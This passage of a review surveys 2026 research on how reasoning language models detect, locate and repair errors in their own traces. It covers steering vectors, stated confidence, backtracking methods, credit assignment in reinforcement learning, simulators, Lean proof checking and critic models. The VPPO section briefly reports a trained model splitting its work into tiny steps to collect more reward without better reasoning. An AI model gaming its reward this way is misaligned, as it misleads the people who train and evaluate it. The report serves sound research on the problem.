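They compare the signal to a thermometer, which can show a fever but can't cure it.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the traces of four reasoning models. In the three models that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the error usually led to a wrong conclusion at the end of the trace. Yet in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems, these models ended the trace with a wrong conclusion and then gave the right final answer. They openly corrected the error in fewer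 than 6% of cases, compared with 43% for the fourth model, Qwen3-4B.

Phan and colleagues infer that the models detect the error without mentioning it. They checked that memory of the test questions didn't explain the pattern, and it persisted when they hid the question, so the models weren't just solving the problem again from the beginning. But a model could also correct the error without detecting it. When it writes up a solution, it has to compute 3 + 4 again, and it may get the sum right this time.

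Silent recovery from the models' own errors was rare, occurring in at most 1.9% of all problems. Because most traces were right, the fairer figure is the share of traces with a wrong conclusion that still led to a right answer. That share was between zero and 11%, depending on the model and the test.

They then took the average difference in hidden state between the silent recoveries and ordinary correct runs, and called it the critique vector. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "however". Adding the vector to the hidden state raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on planted errors in GSM8K from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also made models slightly better at locating errors, by about 5 points on the faulty solutions in ProcessBench and, for Qwen3-4B, from 52% to 56% on those in BIG-Bench Mistake. In a few cases,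 the steered models also rejected more of the correct solutions.

The two papers disagree about whether an internal error signal can change the outcome. Phan and colleagues find that it can, while Yuan and colleagues find that it is only a readout. Much of the difference may come from how they intervened. Phan and colleagues strengthened the signal, whereas Yuan and colleagues removed the component that predicted an error. If that component works like an alarm, there is no reason why switching it off should have helped.

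The measurements also conflict less than the conclusions. On problems without inserted errors, the critique vector added at most 1.4 points on a standard set of 500 competition problems and two problems out of 30 on AIME, about as small a gain as Yuan and colleagues found. Its large effects were on simple errors that the experimenters had inserted.

### Stated confidence at the first error

Some systems ask a model to state its confidence after every step and backtrack when that confidence falls. Theron tested whether it falls, using four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step, the model estimated the probability that the step was right and the probability that everything so far was right. Theron kept only problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and had Claude Opus 5.5 mark the first error in 2,017 faulty traces.

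The models' average stated confidence at the first error was between 95.1% and 99.9%. In Llama 3.1 8B, confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of the errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. The other models showed such drops at no more than 1.6% of the errors. Among steps at the same position in a trace, stated confidence separated traces that had gone wrong from those that had not with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, which is close to guessing.

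Theron then cut traces off just after the first faulty step, replaced the model's stated confidence with a number he chose, and had the model continue. He did the same after sound steps.

| Continuations that reached the right answer (%) | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a faulty step, confidence set to 95% | 21.2 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| After a faulty step, confidence set to 10% | 27.5 | 20.8 | 8.4 | 24.5 |
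| The same, with an instruction to recheck below 50% | 38.0 | 32.5 | 9.4 | 38.5 |
| After a faulty step, with a sentence that the step contains an error | 37.0 | 35.2 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| After a sound step, confidence set to 95% | 92.6 | 81.8 | 69.7 | 93.8 |
| After a sound step, confidence set to 10% | 89.1 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 75.7 |

A low number made every model recover more often, even though it didn't indicate what was wrong. Theron concludes that the bottleneck is noticing the error, not repairing it. The claim about noticing is well supported, but the claim about repair is doubtful. Even when the models were told plainly that the step was wrong, more than half of each model's continuations were still wrong, on problems that the model could solve.

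By Theron's counts, ordinary attempts on the same pool of problems succeeded about 61% of the time for Qwen, 55% for Llama, 42% for Mistral and 60% for Phi-4. The faulty traces probably come from the harder problems in the pool, so these rates aren't exactly comparable with the rates of success after a marked error. Still, the models would probably have done better to start over than to continue from a marked error, which supports the objection that resampling and repair are different skills.

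Low confidence also did harm after a sound step, where setting it to 10% made Llama lose 13 points. Theron calculates that an outside monitor that inserts such low values would help Llama only if at least 56% of its alarms were correct, and Qwen only if at least 36% were.

Theron leaves open three possible causes. A model may be committed to continuing as if the step it just wrote were right. It may be unable to judge the step at all. Or it may have some internal uncertainty that isn't reflected in the number it writes, as the probes of Yuan and colleagues would suggest.

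### One exact step or any valid route

Some of the gap would exist even for a model with none of these weaknesses, because finding an error and repairing it require different work. Suppose a trace has ten steps and the first error is in step 6. A checker can give eleven answers, a step from 1 to 10 or "no error", and only one is correct. If it goes step by step, it has to accept five correct steps and reject the sixth, which takes six right judgements in a row. A model that repairs the trace starting from the five correct steps has to write five more.

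The table assumes that the model gets each judgement, or each new step, right with the same probability and independently of the others. It also assumes that when the model gets several tries, something outside the model picks out a right answer if there is one.

| Task | 95% right per step | 80% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| Name step 6 as the first error | 74% | 26% |
| Report no error in a sound ten-step trace | 60% | 11% |
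| Repair from step 6, one try | 77% | 33% |
| Repair from step 6, three tries | 99% | 70% |
| Start over, one try | 60% | 11% |
| Start over, three tries | 94% | 29% |

Models locate and repair errors nearly equally well on a single try. The large difference comes from extra tries. A model can retry a repair whenever a check on the answer fails, but it has no comparable signal when it names the wrong step. In the probe experiments, Qwen2.5-3B solved 60% of the problems on its first attempt and 88% at least once in 12 attempts, while reviewing the answers known to be wrong raised the total only to 61%.

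Correction can also succeed by more than one route. In the shopping problem, a new attempt could subtract 12 dollars from the 50-dollar note and then another 30, without ever adding up the bill, and still reach 8. The only correct label for the old trace would still be step 2. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* calls the 2023 result "perhaps unsurprising" because resampling from a correct prefix needs only the abilities that the model used the first time.

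To locate an error, a model must also distinguish the step where it began from the step where it shows, which it doesn't have to do to repair the answer. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) prompts the model for the step where the error began, with a warning that a misreading can look fine for several steps before it surfaces. Srivatsa and colleagues found that when the error was a misunderstanding of the question, models tended to place it much later than it occurred.

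The same arithmetic allows the gap to reverse. If a model judges steps with 95% accuracy but writes new ones correctly only 80% of the time, it locates the error 74% of the time and repairs it in one try 33% of the time. o1-mini showed a similar pattern on the hardest problems in ProcessBench, where it located most errors but could correct far fewer. Blindness to one's own errors can't alone explain that reversal.

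The evidence suggests that ordinary chat models miss slips planted in their replies because they don't question the text, since the same model corrects the same slip in a user's message and training on a few thousand traces removes most of the difference. When the error is the model's own, a limited ability to judge the step seems to matter more. In Theron's experiment, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B stated near-total confidence at their errors. When Tsui presented the same two models with their own ProcessBench errors as a user's work, they left about nine in ten uncorrected. However, the two experiments used different problems, and some of Tsui's may have been too hard for the models. Theron proposes, but didn't run, a more direct test that would show a model its own faulty trace in a fresh prompt, on a problem it can solve, and compare its judgement with the confidence it stated while writing.

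## Methods that help a model locate its own errors, 2026

Theron proposed testing a model by showing it its own faulty trace in a fresh prompt. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and two universities, describes a correction method called Thought-ICS that includes a similar stage. After the model solves a problem and learns that its answer is wrong, it rereads its steps and identifies the first faulty one. The main difference from Theron's proposal is that the model in Thought-ICS knows there is an error to find.

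### One thought at a time

ICS stands for Iterative Correction Sampling. The loop works like this:

1. The model writes one step, which should be a single observation, calculation or deduction in its own paragraph. A program stops it at the paragraph break, adds the step to the trace and asks for the next one, until the model gives an answer.
2. A verifier judges the answer. If it accepts the answer, the loop ends. The verifier can be the model itself or an oracle, meaning a source of labels that the experiment treats as correct, here the known answer.
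3. The program numbers the steps and shows the whole trace to the same model, which has to name the first faulty step without solving the problem again.
4. The program cuts the trace just before that step, and the model continues from there. In the basic version it doesn't see what the program deleted.
5. The new answer goes back to the verifier, for up to ten rounds.

The fourth stage is backtracking, much as Tyen and colleagues used it in 2023, except that the model that made the error also locates it.

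In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. In step 3, it chose a method that doesn't work: projecting a vector joining the lines onto a vector perpendicular to them. When it was told that its answer was wrong, it attributed the error to step 4, where it had started to carry out the method. The next attempt therefore kept step 3, used a different perpendicular vector and reached another wrong answer. This time the model attributed the error to step 3, dropped that step, switched to a standard formula and got the right answer, 7.

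The team tested eight open models: three from the Llama 3 family, three from Qwen2.5, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The smallest has 3 billion parameters. The 540 problems came from three sets of competition mathematics and three multiple-choice sets, which cover word problems, everyday knowledge and graduate-level science. The gpt-oss models normally reason privately before they answer, but the team made them skip that step so that all the reasoning in a solution would be visible.

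### Where the models placed the error

The team had no human labels to score the locations against, so three Claude models (an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku) each independently named the first faulty step. If at least two agreed, their choice became the reference. If all three differed, the team used the middle one, so answers of 2, 4 and 7 would give step 4. All three agreed in 68% of cases, and their answers were within one step of each other in 79%.

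That is fairly good agreement, but models from one company may make the same mistakes, so agreement doesn't show that they were right. Samanta and colleagues accept this and use the labels only to compare methods, not to measure absolute accuracy.

A location left a clean prefix if it was at or before the reference step. This happened in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. For comparison, the team joined the steps into one text and asked the model to quote the exact words where the error began. This left a clean prefix in only 17% to 67% of cases.

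An earlier abstract of *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* claimed that models locate errors reliably in structured traces and fail to do so in unstructured ones. The December 2026 revision claims only that structure makes them more reliable. Even this may overstate the benefit of structure. Models identified errors in unstructured traces by quoting the text, and the matching program could not find the quoted words in 26.9% of cases, whereas only 0.8% of the step numbers given for structured traces were unusable. Each failed match counted as a failure to locate the error, even if the model had identified the right place.

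The paper also compares the two methods on only the responses where both gave a usable location. Across the eight models, its figures work out to a clean prefix about 68% of the time with step numbers and 65% with quotes. Step numbers had the clearest advantage in Qwen2.5 14B, which placed the error too late in 30% of cases with numbers and 45% with quotes. Among the four smallest models tested, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, it was the only one where step numbers clearly did better.

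Both methods also worked on the same first solution, which the model had written one thought at a time. The comparison therefore tests numbered steps against quotations, but not whether writing one thought at a time makes errors easier to find. Numbering the steps is still worth doing because it takes little effort and nearly eliminates unusable answers.

### Repair when an oracle gives the verdict

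With the oracle identifying which answers were wrong, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Across all models and problems, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 71.9%. The version with quotations reached 66.7%, and a majority vote among ten separate answers reached 59.2%.

The majority vote had no oracle, though, and the paper doesn't report how often ten fresh attempts would include a right answer. Chance could explain much of the loop's success, since ten blind guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. By the paper's scores, the loop fixed about 56% of the wrong multiple-choice answers and 32% of the wrong answers to competition problems, where guessing rarely works.

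Some of the first answers may also have been marked wrong only because the scoring program could not read them. The smallest Llama model started at 17% on the science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Comparing retries gives better evidence that the location matters. On average, retries from a clean prefix succeeded 2.7 times as often as retries from a prefix that still contained the error. Some of that difference probably comes from the problems themselves, because a model is more likely to find its error in a problem it nearly understands. But a leftover error can also do direct harm. In the parallel-lines example, the model kept using the bad method until the program removed it.

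The larger models often matched the reference step exactly, and reusing the prefix saved an average of 30% of the text that full retries would have needed. The models therefore weren't getting clean prefixes just by cutting very early.

### Repair when the model gives the verdict

Outside an experiment, the model isn't given the correct answer, so it has to decide which of its answers to revise. In this version, it can also cancel the revision at the next stage by reporting that no step is faulty. The table shows how well each model judged its first answers and how many points the loop added. For the last column, the model also saw its own written criticism when it looked for the error and tried again.

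| Model | Recall, first check | Specificity, first check | Gain with oracle | Gain with own verdict | Gain with own verdict and criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77% | 43% | +29.1 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Llama 8B | 59% | 77% | +30.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 70B | 42% | 91% | +15.0 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 95% | +16.7 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21% | 97% | +18.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
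| Qwen2.5 32B | 43% | 95% | +14.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85% | 89% | +21.5 | +10.4 | +19.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 92% | +18.5 | +11.1 | +22.0 |
| All | 55% | 89% | +20.5 | +3.3 | +5.3 |

Using their own verdicts without criticism, the models fixed 10.8% of the wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. By the break-even rule, such a loop helps only if the model's initial accuracy is below 10.8 ÷ (10.8 + 3.9), or about 73%. Initial accuracy averaged about 51%, so accuracy rose by 3.3 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 2.4 points. However, these averages cover very different models, and the two gpt-oss models account for about four fifths of the total gain.

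With the oracle, the same procedure fixed 42% of the wrong answers and broke none. This large difference is why Samanta and colleagues now call self-verification the bottleneck. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, recognised only 21% of its wrong answers at the first check, so most of them left the loop before the model could look for the error.

Over all the checks in the loop, recall was 75.7% and specificity 74.9%, compared with 55% and 89% at the first check. The team interprets this as the model getting worse at recognising right answers over time. A simpler explanation is that the loop changes which answers are left to check. Suppose a model always accepts 90 of its 100 right answers and always rejects the other 10. Its specificity is 90% at the first check, but those 90 answers then leave the loop. If the retry leaves the other 10 unchanged, specificity at the second check is zero, even though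 the model's judgement hasn't changed. Recall rises similarly, because the wrong answers that a model tends to accept leave early.

The team also tried a stricter check, based on an earlier method called Chain-of-Verification. The model writes up to five questions about facts or calculations in its solution, answers each one without seeing the solution, and then compares the results. Recall at the first check rose from 55% to 59%, while specificity stayed at 89%. The combination of this check and written criticism, called Thought-ICS-F, gave an average gain of 6.1 points.

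Oddly, gpt-oss-120b gained more from its own verdicts and criticism than from the oracle's verdicts alone. Its accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 28% to 83% with Thought-ICS-F, compared with 32% to 59% with the oracle version. Its first solutions were about 500 tokens long, but it wrote about 10,000 tokens per problem while checking, so it may well have solved the problem properly during the check and passed the result on in its criticism.

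If so, the location matters less for this model than the long check. The results of Self-Refine, which also writes criticism but then starts the solution from scratch, also suggest this. Thought-ICS-F beat Self-Refine by only 2.4 points on gpt-oss-120b and 1.1 on gpt-oss-20b, and both differences could be chance. On Llama 70B and Qwen2.5 32B the lead was 3.7 points, which is unlikely to be chance, so keeping the good steps seems to have helped those two models. For models below 14 billion parameters, Thought-ICS-F had no clear advantage over Self-Refine.

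### Finding the step that feedback makes less likely

Thought-ICS relies on the model to write the number of the step where it made an error. TTEL, introduced in *Test-Time Scaling via Error Localization* (Chitale, Madhavan and colleagues, 2026), uses the model's probabilities instead. It needs some feedback on the failed attempt, either a fixed message or information from the environment, such as a failed test.

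The program has the model assign a probability to every token of the failed attempt twice, once with the feedback in the prompt and once without it. In the shopping trace, for example, adding the feedback might barely change the probability of "12 dollars" in step 1 but make "35" in step 2 much less likely. The program would then treat "35" as the location of the error, cut the text there and generate a new continuation.

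Qwen3-8B solved 71.0% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench with up to 64 attempts per problem. It generated about 360,000 tokens, compared with 735,000 for independent attempts. Chitale and colleagues also report better results for a given number of tokens on two sets of competition mathematics problems, using Qwen3-8B and a smaller reasoning model.

This is closer to the comparison missing from the Thought-ICS experiment, because it compares backtracking with starting over and accounts for the computation each uses. Backtracking helps largely by saving computation, since the model doesn't have to write the good opening steps again. The score counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 attempts is right, so a user would still need tests to identify the correct one.

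TTEL works only if feedback changes the model's probabilities at the right place. It might therefore do badly on the confident errors in *Feedback Friction*, which explanations rarely changed.

### Comparing a step with other attempts

Another way to find suspicious steps is to compare them with the steps in successful solutions. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample 20 traces for each question and separate those with right answers from the rest. A step gets a high score if the successful traces contain something similar. Here "confidence" means agreement with those traces, not how sure the model is. The method needs only the text, so it also works on models whose internal probabilities are private.

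The simpler of their two algorithms, NIBS, needs no training. In one version, it takes a step, finds the most similar step in each successful trace and averages the similarities. In the shopping problem, successful traces would give the cost of the notebooks as 30 dollars, so the step that gives it as 35 should stand out.

How well the program tells right steps from wrong ones depends on how it measures similarity. A measure of general resemblance rates "6 × 5 = 35" and "6 × 5 = 30" as almost identical. On Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to school problems, such a measure had an AUROC of only 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Checking whether one statement implies the other raised the AUROC to 0.71.

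The second algorithm, GIBS, also considers how steps depend on each other:

1. The program turns each trace into a graph, which records each intermediate result and the results it depends on.
2. It compares the graph with those of successful traces and finds the largest part they share.
3. A small neural network learns from 2,000 graphs to predict which steps belong to the shared part.
4. For a new trace, the network's prediction for each step is its confidence score. The program no longer needs to know the right answer.

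Steps after an error are often easy to recognise as wrong, which could inflate the results. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore ran a separate test that compared only the first wrong step of each faulty trace with sound steps. The questions required the model to combine several facts, and GPT-4o labelled the steps. The table gives the AUROC.

| How the step got its score | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
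|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgement of the step | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Model's uncertainty about the tokens | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| NIBS, by implication | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| GIBS | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The first row is consistent with Theron's finding that a model's stated confidence gives almost no indication of where it went wrong. Comparing traces works better, although for Phi-4-reasoning, GIBS did no better than token uncertainty. In a small manual check, the step with the lowest GIBS score matched the step people had identified as wrong in 40 of 50 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 30 of 50 by Phi-4-reasoning.

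This approach needs successful traces, which limits where it is useful. If someone already knows the right answer, the model doesn't need to repair the wrong one, though the error's location can still help diagnose the model. The team therefore also tried treating the majority answer as right. This barely changed the AUROC for Phi-4-reasoning but lowered Llama's from 0.65 to 0.57, because Llama's majority answer was often wrong. An error that most traces share would look like agreement and get a high score.

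The scores also seemed to help models fix their errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave models one chance to revise wrong answers, and those that saw which steps had low scores succeeded more often than those told only that the answer was wrong, with an improvement of up to 13.5%. But the prompt with scores also included the earlier trace and told the model to give a different answer, so some of the gain could come from these additions.

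*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller benefit. A trained detector marked suspicious words in wrong solutions, and GPT-4o mini then tried to correct the solutions. It succeeded 19.9% of the time with these marks, 16.9% without any marks, and 19.1% when the marks covered whole paragraphs, so pointing to the exact words added little.

### Using the first error in training

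Knowing where an error occurred can also improve a model's training, where right answers are usually available. In the common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes everything in the right attempts more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely. Training on the shopping trace would discourage its correct first step as much as its faulty second one. GRPO, the standard method in the experiments below, scores each attempt relative to the average of its group but gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

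In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, the group behind Thought-ICS uses the model's own locations to divide the credit more precisely. Its method, SRPO, does the following for each problem:

1. The model makes fresh attempts until one fails.
2. It rereads the failed attempt and names the first faulty step.
3. The program cuts the attempt before that step, and the model writes four new continuations.
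4. Training compares the four continuations with each other and changes only the probabilities of the new text. The shared opening gets neither credit nor blame.
5. Four ordinary attempts from the start of the problem also contribute, in the usual way.

As a control, the group ran the same procedure with the cut at a random step.

It also calculates how much a perfect locator could help in theory. Let *p* be the chance that the model, at a random point in its reasoning, is in a position where a better next step would make a substantial difference. If training can go straight to those positions, the number of samples it needs falls by a factor of 1/*p*². If *p* is 20%, training needs 25 times fewer samples. The proof covers a single update of an idealised algorithm and assumes that the locator is never wrong.

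Error locators are often wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the locations chosen by a trained 7-billion-parameter model and found that only about half left a clean prefix, meaning that the reasoning before the chosen location had no errors. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the prefix was clean and in 16.3% when it was faulty.

The clearest benefit was in programming, where SRPO reached the same pass rates on LiveCodeBench two to three times faster than GRPO. Random cuts were no faster than GRPO, so the speedup must have come from choosing where to cut. However, the model was trained and tested on the same 383 problems, with different test cases, so this shows that it learned those problems faster but doesn't show whether the skill carries over to new ones.

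The broader results are harder to interpret. The group trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO scored highest on seven of them with Qwen2.5 14B and on six with OLMo 3 7B. But on olympiad problems, the kind it had trained on, Qwen scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% after. Its large gains were on everyday knowledge, from 65.8% to 80.6%, and physics, from 26.6% to 45.5%. Random cuts produced most of both gains. This pattern suggests that the model learned something more general than how to solve olympiad problems, such as how to present its answers.

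Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a process reward model to locate the first error instead. Their method, VPPO, treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error. Every token in a correct attempt gets a credit of 1. In a wrong attempt, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average credit.

This gives the model something to learn from even when all its attempts fail. Suppose every attempt in a group is wrong, but the first half of each one is sound. The average credit is 0.25, so the sound half ends up with +0.25 and the rest with −0.25. Under GRPO, all the attempts would have the same score, so the model would learn nothing from the problem.

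Failed attempts often contain steps worth keeping. In a sample of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% had at least one correct step before the error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the trace on average. On eight AIME problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. However, it had 32 tries from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem, and nobody knows how many of the eight it would have solved with 1,024 fresh attempts.

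Rewarding every step before the error taught the model to split its work into many tiny steps, which put more text in the rewarded part without improving the reasoning. The team reduced this effect by leaving the last tokens before the error unrewarded, usually as many as the question contains.

| Average over eight mathematics benchmarks | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with step scores averaged in | VPPO |
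|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO's lead over GRPO is modest, at 1.4 to 1.9 points, but it appears in all three models. Averaging the step scores into the reward gave worse results than using no step scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that the exact scores are too noisy to serve as rewards, but that the point where they first drop is more reliable. Researchers already test step-scoring models on finding the first error, so the team could use ProcessBench to choose the 0.8 threshold.

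## Where to put external checks on model reasoning

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, models tried to locate their own errors, and the steps before the point they picked were error-free in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. People and programs outside the model can often do better, but checking takes time and money, so whoever oversees the model's work has to decide what to spend them on. Judging whether the answer is right usually takes the least time and money, locating the first error takes more, and writing a full critique takes the most.

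### When a location is worth its price

Suppose a sound verifier exists. A fresh attempt takes *c* units of compute to write and *v* to verify, and it succeeds with probability *p*. The model needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a right answer takes (*c* + *v*)/*p* units in expectation. A restart from an error-free prefix takes less compute to write, *c*′, and succeeds with a higher probability, *q*, so the expected compute is (*c*′ + *v*)/*q*. Locating the error is worthwhile if it takes less compute than the difference between the two.

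The table is for a hypothetical model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. Writing one step counts as 1 unit of work.

| Steps | First error | Cost of verifying an answer | Expected cost, starting over | Expected cost, from clean prefix | Most that the location is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Step 2 | 1 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | Step 2 | 100 | 178 | 159 | 19 |
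| 25 | Step 13 | 1 | 362 | 55 | 307 |
| 50 | Step 26 | 1 | 9,900 | 360 | 9,500 |

For the short trace with a cheap verifier, the model should start over. For the longer traces, the choice depends on who reads them. If a person's reading costs 100 times as much per step as the model's writing, reading to step 13 of the 25-step trace costs 1,300 units, so resampling is still cheaper. In a longer trace, reading to step 26 costs 2,600 units and saves 9,500. Real errors tend to cluster on hard steps, so knowing an error's location is worth less than these figures suggest.

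This calculation no longer applies without a sound verifier. In that case, searching for the first error also provides a way to judge whether the solution is correct.

Checking where the reasoning goes wrong is also more useful than checking only the final answer when the reasoning itself has to be right, as in a proof or a worked solution for training another model. Many of the solutions in ProcessBench that reach the right answer contain faulty steps, which a check on the answer alone would miss.

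A full critique is most justified when the model can't write the right step even from a clean prefix, because more retries will seldom help. But in *Feedback Friction*, most confident errors remained even after good explanations, so for some problems a critique may be most useful for helping a person finish the work.

### One hundred wrong traces

Thought-ICS retries succeeded 2.7 times as often from a clean prefix as from a faulty one, so we can roughly estimate how much locating errors more accurately would help. Suppose there are 100 wrong traces and a retry from a faulty prefix succeeds 10% of the time, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. A retry from a clean prefix would then succeed 27% of the time.

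| Clean prefixes | Corrected from clean prefixes | Corrected from faulty prefixes | Total corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 16.8 |
| 90 of 100 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 25.3 |

Raising the share of clean prefixes from 40% to 90% increases the number of corrected traces from about 17 to 25. If a person has to read all 100 traces to do this, each additional right answer takes about 12 readings. The mathematicians who labelled the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify spent about two and a half hours on each solution. At that rate, each additional right answer would take about 30 hours of expert time.

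The ratio of 2.7 probably overstates the effect of the location, because clean prefixes may be more common on easier problems. If a clean prefix itself raised the success rate only from 10% to 15%, the better locations would add 2.5 corrections instead of 8.5.

A sound verifier changes the choice again, because the program can then retry each trace twice and keep an answer that passes. If the two retries are independent, they correct about 30 of the 100 traces even when only 40 prefixes are clean, which is more than a single retry corrects with 90 clean prefixes. With 90 clean prefixes, two retries correct about 44. An overseer who has a verifier should therefore retry first and get error locations only for the traces that still fail.

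### Programs that find the first illegal move

Where a task has exact rules, a program can find the first error at almost no cost. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, used this to improve a model's plans in five puzzles, including a maze, Blocksworld and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid. Their method works like this:

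1. The prompt describes a set of routines, such as one that lists the legal moves from a cell, but leaves out their code. The model plans by writing down what each routine would return.
2. A simulator carries out the planned moves until it reaches an illegal one. It ignores everything after that, because an illegal move leaves the puzzle in an undefined state.
3. The simulator works out what the routine should have returned, for example that the only legal moves from cell (3, 4) are north and south.
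4. The program adds this correction to the prompt as an example.

In every puzzle except Blocksworld, the program could also correct the first legal but wasteful move. After 60 practice problems, the prompt stays fixed, and the model solves new problems without a checker. The table shows DeepSeek V3's results on 100 test problems per puzzle. The last column shows a different method that let the model query a checker about each move during the test.

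| Puzzle | Legal plans: before / after corrections | Plans that reached the goal: before / after corrections | Reached the goal with a checker during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid with two rooms | 40% / 89% | 33% / 89% | 45% |
| 10×10 maze | 20% / 40% | 16% / 21% | 5% |
| Sokoban grid without boxes | 21% / 63% | 17% / 49% | 13% |
| Sokoban with one box | 19% / 46% | 13% / 20% | 0% |
| Blocksworld | 50% / 68% | 48% / 66% | 51% |

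The abstract compares the 89% on the small grid with 59% for the best rival method, a majority vote among five plans. The 49-point gain over the same prompt before any corrections is a better measure of the corrections' effect. The method is attractive to an overseer because 60 rounds of checking improve every later plan.

The method's lead over the checker used during the test is harder to interpret. On the small grid, 45% of the plans made with that checker were still illegal even though the model could check every move, so the model evidently made poor use of the checker's answers.

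Some of the gain may also come from learning a map. The test problems varied the start and the goal, and a list of legal moves from cell (3, 4) applies to only one layout. Blocksworld, which has no map to learn, had the smallest gain in legal plans of the five, at 18 points, though the maze gained only 20. Legal moves also don't guarantee a good plan. In Sokoban with one box, fewer than half of the legal plans reached the goal.

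These corrections give both the location of the faulty step and its right result. To see how much the right result matters, Kumar and Cohen kept the simulator's locations but changed the corrections in tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 on the maze. The share of legal plans was 57% with correct results, 36% when half of the results were random, and 35% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the results with the maze in view.

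Kumar and Cohen call this tolerance of imperfect feedback, but they compare the weaker corrections with correct ones, not with the same model given no corrections, so it isn't clear how much the weaker ones helped. The experiment does show that finding the right step helps much less when its correction is unreliable.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a proof checker can do the simulator's job. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. When a step fails, Lean reports the step's line and column, usually with the facts available at that point and the claim still to be proved.

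Suppose someone writes the shopping trace in Lean as a series of small claims. Lean reports an error at the claim that 6 × 5 = 35. It can then provisionally accept that claim and check the rest, so 12 + 35 = 47 passes. This matches the annotators' usual label, which places the error in step 2 and marks step 3 as correct given what precedes it.

Lean's acceptance is very strong evidence that a formal proof is right, but its error messages need interpretation. Lean rejects even a true step if the proof leaves out too much detail, and a badly stated definition may cause no error until a later step uses it.

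Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) shows how far this can go. The theorem classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean version in 24 days. It has 43.1 million lines, or nearly 2,900 for each page of the original.

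The translation exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample to a claim in a 1986 proof by Walter.

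Finding the false claim did not repair the proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the claim by taking an alternative route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. 虎嗅网 reports that this required a new theorem, which the team proved with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon. The classification itself still held, so checking only the conclusion would not have exposed the faulty step in its proof.

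People still have a role when a checker does the line-by-line work. FormaTheoria, a project led from Tsinghua University, has produced Lean proofs of four theorems on the way to the same classification. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the project found wrong symbols, shifted indices and misplaced factors in the published texts. When the program reaches something doubtful, it stops and refers the question to a person. This division of labour seems sensible because the program reads every line and the experts see only the few that need judgement.

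### People working with critic models

Most reasoning has no simulator or formal version, so a person has to check it, perhaps with a model's help. In an early test of this approach at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT locates an error by quoting the passage and explains what is wrong with it.

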